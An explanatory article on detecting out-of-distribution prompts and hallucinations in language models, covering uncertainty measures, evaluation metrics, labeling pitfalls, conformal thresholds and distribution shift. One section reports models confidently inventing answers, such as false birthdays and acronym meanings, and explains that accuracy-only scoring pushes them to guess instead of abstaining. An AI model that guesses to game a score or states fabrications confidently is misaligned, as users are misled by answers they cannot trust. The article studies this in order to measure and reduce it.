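# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Prompts to Language Models by Their Uncertainty, and the Risk of Hallucination on Unseen Tasks

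## What makes a prompt out of distribution, and why that is not the same as a wrong answer

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, by continuing the text. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising prompts that come from a different source than the reference distribution, which is the body of prompts treated as familiar. Engineers want to detect these prompts because a model answers them as fluently as ordinary ones, and some of those answers are hallucinations, meaning they are plausible but false or unsupported.

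Language models answer many out-of-distribution prompts correctly and many ordinary ones incorrectly, but writers on the subject often treat being out of distribution and being wrong as the same problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory book, says that a model facing an input outside its training "will answer incorrectly". That holds for an image classifier looking at an object it has no class for, but it is a poor guide to language models.

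### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit z and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

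Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The system picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

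Nothing in this procedure checks whether the answer is true. The probabilities sum to one whatever the prompt, and "I don't know" is a string of tokens with a probability like any other. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as a classification, in which the network's last layer is the classifier and the tokens, often hundreds of thousands of them, are the classes. This is why methods from older research on classifiers seem as if they should also work for language models.

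### Where OOD detection began

That older work goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*; a later survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), credits them with coining the term. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten outputs, and softmax makes their probabilities sum to one, so the classifier returns a digit even when given a letter of the alphabet. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave such a classifier random noise, the digit it chose had an average probability of 91%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only cats and dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to have the features that separate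 cats from dogs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated two problems as related but separate: predicting whether a classifier will make an error, and predicting whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They tested maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the model's top choice, as a signal for both. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

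For a network that judged whether film reviews were favourable, MSP separated correct judgements from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82, and film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. On newsgroup posts, MSP was better at spotting errors (0.89) than at spotting posts on subjects that the researchers had left out of training (0.75). So even in the founding experiments, MSP's score on one task was a poor guide to its score on the other.

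The product reviews also show that an unfamiliar input can have a good answer. Researchers call this a covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the old labels still apply. In a semantic shift, such as the airplane, the correct label is not among the classes, so the classifier cannot be right. This is the only setting in which an unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong answer, and it largely disappears for a language model, whose vocabulary can spell out almost any answer. The model may still lack the knowledge or skill to answer correctly.

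### Unseen relative to what

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input x as out of distribution if p(x) < ε, where p is the distribution that generates the familiar data and ε is a small threshold. Whoever applies this definition must choose both p and ε. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the choice of distribution to the application, and most experiments avoid choosing a threshold by taking two datasets and labeling one of them familiar.

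The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is blurred even for small image collections. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. The pictures don't clearly leave the distribution at any step. They argue that, strictly, only the training examples are indisputably in distribution.

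Outsiders rarely know what examples a language model was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests whose results it reports. Access to the data would not solve the problem, because the corpora are so large. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer, reports training its V4 models on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, and Liu and colleagues note that computing statistics over such a corpus is prohibitively expensive.

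One way to tell whether a prompt is out of distribution is to train a model on data whose contents are fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, then adds typos to the test stories. The researchers could be nearly certain that the typos were new to the model, but only because they used a toy model.

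For any model in real use, "unseen" therefore needs completing, and researchers complete it with three different bodies of text.

**Pretraining data** are the large, general corpora from which a model first learns. A prompt unlike anything in them would be new in the strongest sense, but almost nobody can show that a given prompt is that new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns that a model can look robust just because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. This warning applies to any supposedly unseen test, including BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

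**Fine-tuning or instruction data** are the smaller datasets developers use to adapt the pretrained model to a job or teach it to follow instructions. With these, the reference can be quite precise. For example, Hofmann and colleagues take a model that summarises BBC articles and treat CNN articles as out of distribution. They cite an earlier finding by Ren and colleagues that such a model often outputs "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary when given CNN articles. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) bases its method on the same reference, using the fine-tuned model to represent the familiar distribution and the pretrained model it came from to represent all other human language.

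**The detector's own data** are the examples used to fit the detector. A common design averages the network's internal representations over a set of prompts and measures how far a new prompt's representation is from that average. A prompt then counts as familiar if it resembles those prompts, regardless of what the model was trained on. Detectors that learn from labelled hallucinations also depend on the examples used to fit them, and Liu and colleagues observe that they can be sensitive to distribution shifts.

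The same prompt can be in distribution relative to one dataset and out of distribution relative to another. A CNN article may well be in a large model's pretraining corpus, but it is out of distribution for the BBC summariser and in distribution for a detector fitted on mixed news.

### Hallucination and two kinds of uncertainty

Definitions of hallucination vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Following earlier work, it separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. Liu and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, which makes experiments easy to score but puts an arithmetic mistake in the same category as an invented biography.

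Many explanations of hallucination appeal to uncertainty, which can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a private person's birthday that never appeared in its training text. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data themselves. For example, more training text would not help a model predict how a fair die will land.

A standard formula separates the two. Imagine many versions of a model, each with parameters Θ that fit the training data about equally well, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

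H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(Y; Θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right is the aleatoric part, the spread within each version's answers. The last term, the mutual information between the answer Y and the parameters, is the epistemic part and measures how much the versions differ from each other. The uncertainty is all aleatoric if every version gives each face of the die one chance in six, and nearly all epistemic if each version gives a high probability to a different birthday.

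Li and colleagues argue that being out of distribution cannot be the same thing as having high epistemic uncertainty, although Hofmann and colleagues, following Ren and colleagues, write that OOD prompts have a lot of it. Their reason is that as familiar data accumulate, the versions of the model converge and epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks whose final layer estimated epistemic uncertainty. More training data made it worse at detecting OOD images, until it did about as well as an ordinary network with no such estimate. The objection seems right as a matter of definition, but it leaves open whether epistemic uncertainty is a useful warning sign in practice, where data on any one subject are often thin.

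### The four cases

A model can answer both familiar and unfamiliar prompts correctly or incorrectly. If the reference distribution is a collection of short English questions about people and places, an OOD detector should flag every prompt from outside it, even those the model answers well. An error detector should instead flag all wrong answers, including those to familiar prompts.

| Case | Prompt | Answer | OOD detector | Error detector |
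|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | What is the capital of France? | Paris | Pass | Pass |
| Familiar and wrong | What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | 3 July (the true date is in autumn) | Pass | Flag |
| Unfamiliar and right | Translate "good morning" into French. | Bonjour | Flag | Pass |
| Unfamiliar and wrong | How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK? | 2 (there is one) | Flag | Flag |

Kalai and colleagues got both wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3 in 2025. The model gave three different false birthdays in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. On the letter count, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

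The two detectors give different results in the middle rows. Someone who uses an OOD detector to catch errors will reject the good translation and accept the false birthday. Guérin and colleagues measured this problem in image classifiers. They knew the source of every picture, so they could simulate a flawless OOD detector and count the errors it caught, over 27 unfamiliar datasets and two network designs. When the unfamiliar pictures showed objects from new classes, the case most favourable to the detector, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most runs, because those errors fell on familiar pictures. With distorted or deliberately manipulated pictures, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct classifications.

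The 7% figure does not carry over to language models, because it depends on how often the classifier errs on familiar pictures and on the mix of pictures in the test. But the same mechanism applies, probably more strongly, because a language model can often be right about something new. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge such monitors by the errors they catch. This is easy when a test set has an answer key, but harder when answers are long and free-form.

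### Why models guess

The confidence of these wrong answers needs a separate explanation. When asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each invented a different answer, with ChatGPT giving "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. They trace confident wrong answers to two causes, one in pretraining and one in how developers score models.

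The pretraining argument starts from the observation that any text generator can double as a judge of validity. Let E be the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid statements, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test this judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The authors prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

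where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and standard pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. No pattern links one person's birthday to another's, so the judge fails on dates it has not met, and the generator must then produce false ones. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors at all. Capitals recur constantly, and models rarely miss them.

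Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give no credit for it. Under plain accuracy scoring, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

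Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. If the penalty is L points, guessing improves the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), or 75% for a penalty of 3. They tested how this affects a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would drop it. With a stated penalty of one point, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

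The theorems describe only pretrained models, before any correction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Rarity also does not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though publications usually get several mentions online. The authors suggest that the network may store such facts poorly.

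A model that has learned to guess will also guess on an unfamiliar prompt, so a fluent answer is no evidence that the model can handle the prompt. But the birthday errors occur because the facts are rare, and an ordinary question can ask for a rare fact, which leaves an OOD detector nothing unusual to detect. The proof also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The paper only conjectures that error rates are higher still when the distributions differ.

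## How a detector is scored and how its threshold is chosen

A detector gives each prompt or answer a score, and an engineer picks a threshold above which the system flags it. Researchers usually evaluate the scores first, because no threshold will work well if the detector ranks prompts badly.

### The same detector on two tasks

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 20 of 100 familiar prompts and 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector gives every unfamiliar prompt a score of 1 and every familiar prompt a score of 0. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 1.0 because every unfamiliar prompt scores higher than every familiar one.

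For error detection, the AUROC compares each of the 60 wrong answers with each of the 140 right ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The wrong answer scores higher when it belongs to an unfamiliar prompt and the right one to a familiar prompt, which happens in 40 × 80 = 3,200 pairs. The scores are equal when both prompts are unfamiliar or both are familiar, in 40 × 60 + 20 × 80 = 4,000 pairs. A tie counts as half, so

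AUROC = (3,200 + 4,000/2) / 8,400 ≈ 0.62

A system that withholds every flagged answer would stop 40 of the 60 errors, along with 60 correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining 100 prompts would be 80%, compared with 70% on all 200.

Even an AUROC of 0.62 overstates how well this detector finds errors. Within either the familiar or the unfamiliar prompts, its AUROC for errors is exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. It scores higher on the combined set only because the two groups have different error rates. A test that mixes an easy dataset with a hard one can therefore make a detector appear to find errors when it only distinguishes the datasets.

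### Other ways to score the same numbers

AUROC stays the same when positive cases become rarer, so it is easy to compare across tests, but it doesn't show how many flags will be false. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how rare positives are. The curve plots precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, against recall, the share of positive cases that are flagged, as the threshold moves. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of positives, which is 0.30 for the errors in the example. The detector above flags two thirds of the errors at a precision of 0.40, but it can flag the last third only by flagging everything, which lowers precision to 0.30, so its AUPR is about 0.37. Without knowing the share of positives, a reader can't tell whether an AUPR of 0.8 is good or poor.

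FPR95 is the share of familiar prompts wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example it is 0%. The counterpart for errors is 100%, because catching 95% of the errors requires flagging some familiar prompts, and these all have the same score, so flagging one means flagging them all. FPR95 describes only one point on the curve. Setting its threshold also requires a sample of unfamiliar prompts, and a threshold that catches 95% of one unfamiliar dataset may catch far fewer of another.

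Some detectors output a probability that the answer is right. The Brier score is the average squared distance between those probabilities and what happened:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score depends on calibration, meaning whether answers with a predicted probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. If the example detector predicts 0 for unfamiliar prompts and 1 for familiar ones, its Brier score is 0.40. If it instead predicts 0.6 and 0.8, the true frequencies of right answers, the score improves to 0.20, although the ranking is the same. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found that rescaling the confidence scores of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B cut its Brier score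 from 0.314 to 0.189 and left its AUROC at 0.779.

The scale of the Brier score also depends on the error rate. If a model is right 95% of the time, predicting 0.95 for every prompt gives a Brier score of about 0.05, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Winkler's score corrects for this by assigning 1 to a perfect predictor and 0 to one that always predicts the model's average accuracy.

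The accuracy-rejection curve is closer to what users experience. The system refuses the most doubtful prompts first, and the curve plots accuracy on the questions still answered against the share refused. In the example, accuracy starts at 70%, rises to 80% once the system has refused all the unfamiliar prompts, and stays there. The area under the curve is about 0.77, compared with 0.70 for refusing at random and 0.95 for a perfect error detector. This area depends on both the model's quality and the detector's. A model that is right 96% of the time and refuses at random scores 0.96, which is higher than the 0.95 the weaker model gets with a perfect detector.

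Someone who knows how many errors they can accept may prefer the predictably valid region, the share of prompts still answered at a fixed error tolerance. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main measure. At a tolerance of 20%, the example detector's region is 50% of prompts, and a perfect error detector's would be 87.5% (140 right answers and 35 wrong ones). At 10%, the example detector's region is empty. The ranking of systems can change with the tolerance. The measure is optimistic because researchers find the best threshold using the test's own answer key, while an engineer has to fix it beforehand.

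### When the positive cases are rare

Suppose 5% of 10,000 prompts are unfamiliar and a detector has an FPR95 of 30%. It catches 475 of the 500 unfamiliar prompts. It also flags 30% of the 9,500 familiar ones, which is 2,850. Its precision is 475 / (475 + 2,850), or about 14%, so there are six false flags for every true one.

This detector may look excellent in a paper. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar prompts follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.94. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision at the same threshold would be 76%. For precision to reach even 50% in the original setting, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 30% to 5%.

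A high base rate of wrong answers can also make a weak detector look good. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a hallucination detector with an AUROC of about 0.69 has a precision of 85% at one threshold. But three-quarters of the answers in that test are wrong, so flagging every answer would give a precision of 75%.

### Deciding which answers are wrong

OOD detection needs no manual labeling, because researchers already know which dataset each prompt came from. For error detection, the answers have to be graded, and since there are thousands of them, researchers usually use software to do it.

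Exact matching accepts an answer only if it equals one of the listed reference answers, apart from details such as capital letters, so it can reject correct answers. Terven and colleagues had a person check 150 responses, with labels proposed by ChatGPT. Of the responses that exact matching had marked as errors, 40 were right, and so were all 64 that it had marked as right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so these counts don't give an overall error rate.

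Word overlap is a less strict test. The most common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. It divides the length of that sequence by the answer's length to get precision and by the reference's length to get recall, then takes their harmonic mean, F1. Researchers then call an answer right if its F1 exceeds a cutoff, often 0.3 or 0.5.

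Labelling answers by an F1 cutoff can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.29 and the right answer counts as a hallucination at a cutoff of 0.3. If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings" and the model writes "the Battle of Bosworth", F1 is 0.75 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

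A third method is to have another language model judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues tested how much the choice of labeling method matters. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets, ran six hallucination detectors, and scored each detector once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE-L and 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had picked these answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L probably does better on an ordinary sample.

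The labels changed which detector looked best. The table shows the AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judging model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (from internal representations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (from internal representations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (from the meanings of ten sampled answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

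Semantic entropy moved from last of these four to first. The paper gives the fall in perplexity's score as 45.9%, which is a percentage of the lower score; the fall is 31% of the starting score. For Llama, however, perplexity and semantic entropy scored about the same with either set of labels, averaged over the three datasets.

Answer length explains much of the difference. In these experiments, every answer longer than 100 tokens fell below the ROUGE-L cutoff, whether or not it was correct, and Eigenscore was strongly correlated with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral). If the labels depend mostly on length, a detector that mostly measures length will agree with them. When Janiak and colleagues lengthened Mistral's answers only by repeating their sentences, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

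Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when bad labels matter. Suppose a fraction a of the answers labelled right are truly right and a fraction b of those labelled wrong are truly wrong. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

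With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. This no longer holds if the labelling mistakes depend on something that also affects the detector's score, such as answer length, and some detectors then gain while others lose. Longer answers tend to have both a lower probability and a lower ROUGE-L F1. A long correct answer can therefore get a low probability and be labelled "wrong", which credits the detector with catching an error the model didn't make.

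To see whether this affects real comparisons, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty signals with seven labelling methods, four datasets and four models. They also checked the labelling methods against 450 answers, each graded by four people, and found that judging models agreed best with the graders. Answer length was a competitive uncertainty signal when the labels came from word overlap, but it came last when a judging model supplied them.

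That last finding conflicts with Janiak and colleagues, who found length useful even when a judging model supplied the labels. The average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.77 and 0.73. Their judge counted refusals as hallucinations, while Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which may have left less variation in length. Either difference could explain the conflict, but neither paper tests this. It seems safest to report length as a baseline alongside any new detector.

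Judging models also have biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that the labels may again favour a detector if the judging model is part of that detector, and they recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* tested six sets of hallucination metrics on 37 language models and found that the metrics often disagree with human judgments.

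### Selective generation

In selective generation, a system releases only the answers it is confident enough in and abstains on the rest. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the system could instead pass those questions to a person. Two measures describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers released. Reporting only one is misleading, since a system that abstains on nearly every question can have a very low selective risk.

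To choose a threshold, an engineer collects calibration questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and labels each answer right or wrong. The detector scores each answer. The engineer then looks for the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among released answers acceptable.

Raw scores such as perplexity rank answers but are hard for a user to interpret. Vashurin and colleagues therefore use the calibration set to convert them into confidence values. One of their methods sorts the calibration answers into bins by score, then uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence for new answers whose scores fall in that bin.

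A threshold may look acceptable on a few hundred questions by luck, especially if the engineer has tried many thresholds. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, guard against this with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. They split the calibration data in half and use the first half to propose candidate thresholds. They then test the candidates on the second half, from strictest to most permissive. A candidate passes if the upper confidence limit on its error rate, not just the observed rate, is below the target. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. If new questions resemble the calibration questions, the true error rate will be below the target with at least 90% probability.

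Certifying an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes at least 45 released answers, even if none is wrong, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. When Saeed and colleagues tried a 5% target with 400 calibration points in the second half, most runs could not certify any threshold, so the system abstained on everything.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction methods turn any score into a threshold with a guarantee, without assuming a particular shape for the score's distribution. They rely on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds when the cases are drawn independently from one source.

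Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, borrow a version from OOD detection. For one detector score it works as follows. Collect a calibration set C of prompts that the model answers correctly, and compute the score sᵢ for each. For a new prompt with score t, compute

q = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as t) / (1 + |C|)

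and flag the prompt if q is at most α, the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 calibration prompts, of which three score as high as the new one, q is 4/100, so the system flags the prompt at α = 5%. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and the chance of landing in the top five is 5%. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combine several scores in this way, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

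The guarantee limits how many good answers the system flags, but not how many errors it misses. It also depends on how answers are labeled. In this study, a prompt counts as correctly answered if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers pass a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.3, so long correct answers may never enter the calibration set. Calibrating on all familiar prompts instead would limit false alarms in OOD detection without needing any unfamiliar examples.

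Another version, split conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, an option's score is the negative of the probability the model gives it. With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score among the correct options, and the set for a new question includes every option whose score doesn't exceed it. The set contains the correct option at least 90% of the time. Some systems answer only if the set has a single member, but the guarantee applies to all questions together, not to the answered ones alone. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that the method is harder to apply to free text, because a correct answer can take too many forms to list.

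Guarantees for abstaining systems come in two forms that are easy to confuse. Some methods limit the probability that the system answers a question and gets it wrong. If it answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, that probability is 5%, but half of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* instead aims to limit the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is what most users would assume the guarantee means.

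Other methods need further assumptions. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compare the model's uncertainty at each token with a reference built from answers judged correct. They derive their error bounds by assuming that the tokens' uncertainties are independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

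### Using a threshold on unfamiliar prompts

Prompts from a new source are generally not exchangeable with the calibration prompts, so the guarantee no longer applies. The threshold may still work, but the error rate among released answers can rise even if the detector separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose a threshold releases 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On the familiar prompts from the first example, it releases 64 right answers and 4 wrong ones, an error rate of 6%. On the unfamiliar prompts, it releases 48 right and 8 wrong, an error rate of 14%, because the model gets more of those prompts wrong.

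*HalluScan* (2026) found that such differences in error rates were the main factor when it applied thresholds tuned on some subject areas to others. Models hallucinated in 93% of its scientific samples and 2.5% of its commonsense ones. Thresholds tuned on areas with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar areas but 0.06 on commonsense questions. The high scores don't show much skill, since flagging every scientific answer would give an F1 of 0.96.

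Terven and colleagues found that a filter calibrated on one set of factual questions failed on another. They asked Qwen3-14B whether its own answer was true, used 500 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA to convert its reply into a probability that the answer was correct, and released answers with a probability above 0.65. On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the filter released 40% of the answers, and 23% of those were wrong, below the intended limit of 35%. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, with the same settings, it released 21% of the answers, and 63% of those were wrong. Under the study's scoring rule, refusing every NQ-Open question would have been better than using the filter.

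The model made more errors on NQ-Open, and the filter's AUROC also fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Training a separate model to select answers helped, but 46% of the NQ-Open answers it released at the same threshold were still wrong. Exact matching inflates these error rates somewhat, since the manual check found right answers marked as errors in both datasets. Both datasets consist of short factual questions in English, so even a fairly small change of source was enough to make the threshold unreliable.

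Saeed and colleagues ran a broader test, in which two small Qwen3 models answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers set a target of at most 10% errors and tried nine kinds of shift, including new subjects, reordered options and questions with no correct option. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests for each. The table shows how many exceeded the target.

| Method | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
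|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Some of the conformal failures would be expected even without any shift, because that method doesn't control the error rate among answered questions. For some datasets, no threshold would have helped much. On bank customers' requests and financial tweets, the smaller model was wrong 30 to 60% of the time even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident about.

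Saeed and colleagues found that being stricter with prompts far from the familiar data made little difference. Used alone, this distance ranked errors little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. They also certified one threshold on familiar data and another on two additional datasets. Applying the stricter of the two to every prompt gave the fewest failures (3 and 2 of 27) but lowered coverage. They noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

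Calibration on varied data has helped before. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a separate model to predict errors, using data that included some out-of-distribution questions from different sources than those in the test. On a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the system could answer 56% at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it used softmax probabilities.

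Changes to the model can also break a guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), changing the sampling temperature or storing the model's parameters at lower precision made the original calibration unreliable, even though the questions stayed the same. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) used a threshold calibrated on claims from GPT-4 to filter claims written by an open-source model, and the share of true claims could fall below the target.

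Some shifts do less damage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) changed only the proportions of familiar question types in a hallucination test. Standard conformal thresholds still roughly met their target on average, though their results varied more than those of an adapted method. Prompts of a wholly new type are a harder case, and Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee of this kind is possible for unseen shifts.

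## Unseen-task test sets and the use of BIG-Bench Hard

A detector has no guarantees on kinds of prompts that the engineer never sampled, so the only way to find out how it handles them is to test it on some. Researchers pick a reference distribution and collect prompts that differ from it in a known respect. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is one such collection, but it is awkward to use because it differs from most reference data in several respects at once.

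### Making prompts unfamiliar

The mildest change is to test on another dataset of the same kind. *DUD* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations, to predict Qwen2.5-7B's errors on the question set HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.829, less than 2% below a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. Such transfer can fail, as Terven and colleagues' TriviaQA filter did on NQ-Open.

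Some test sets keep the question format but change the subject. For example, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) contrasts the science questions in OpenBookQA with questions on law and medicine.

*CALIBER* (2026) tests a larger shift, a change of task type. It trains models to state their confidence on maths problems, then tests them on science and trivia questions. It measures expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are binned by confidence. On two of the three new datasets, GPQA and TriviaQA, the method had a lower ECE than the best rival that gives a single confidence value. Some rivals were slightly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

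The reference can also be the worked examples in the prompt. In *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-13B sort sentences into six emotions after reading a few labelled examples. They then replaced the examples with ones from an unrelated task, judging whether English sentences are grammatical. Their signal was the entropy of the model's answer, averaged over several sets of examples. They call this epistemic uncertainty, although in the standard formula an average of entropies is the aleatoric part. The signal detected the unrelated examples well, with an AUROC of 0.94. It was much worse at detecting misclassified sentences, with an AUROC of 0.67 when the examples were unrelated and 0.68 when they were the proper ones.

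In another test, Ling and colleagues removed sadness and anger from the list of permitted answers, so that a sad or angry sentence had no correct label. This is like showing an airplane to a classifier of cats and dogs. The same signal detected these sentences with an AUROC of 0.59 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.66 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The signal was much weaker in this setting, the only one where detecting unfamiliar inputs would also have caught errors.

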